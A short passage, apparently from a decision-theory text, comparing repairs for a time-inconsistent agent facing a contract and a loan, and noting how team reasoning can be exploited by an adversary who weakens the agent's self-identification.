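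A self that identifies with the person refuses the loan whether or not the agent has signed the first contract. If the person values all days equally, the first contract gains $45 and the loan loses $55, so the best plan is to sign the first contract and refuse the loan. Adding up the two selves' payoffs also favours refusing in both cases. Team reasoning gives the agent the most money of any of these repairs, but it protects the agent only on days when the self identifies with the person. An adversary who understood this would try to weaken that identification by showing the agent $50 in cash and talking about Friday.
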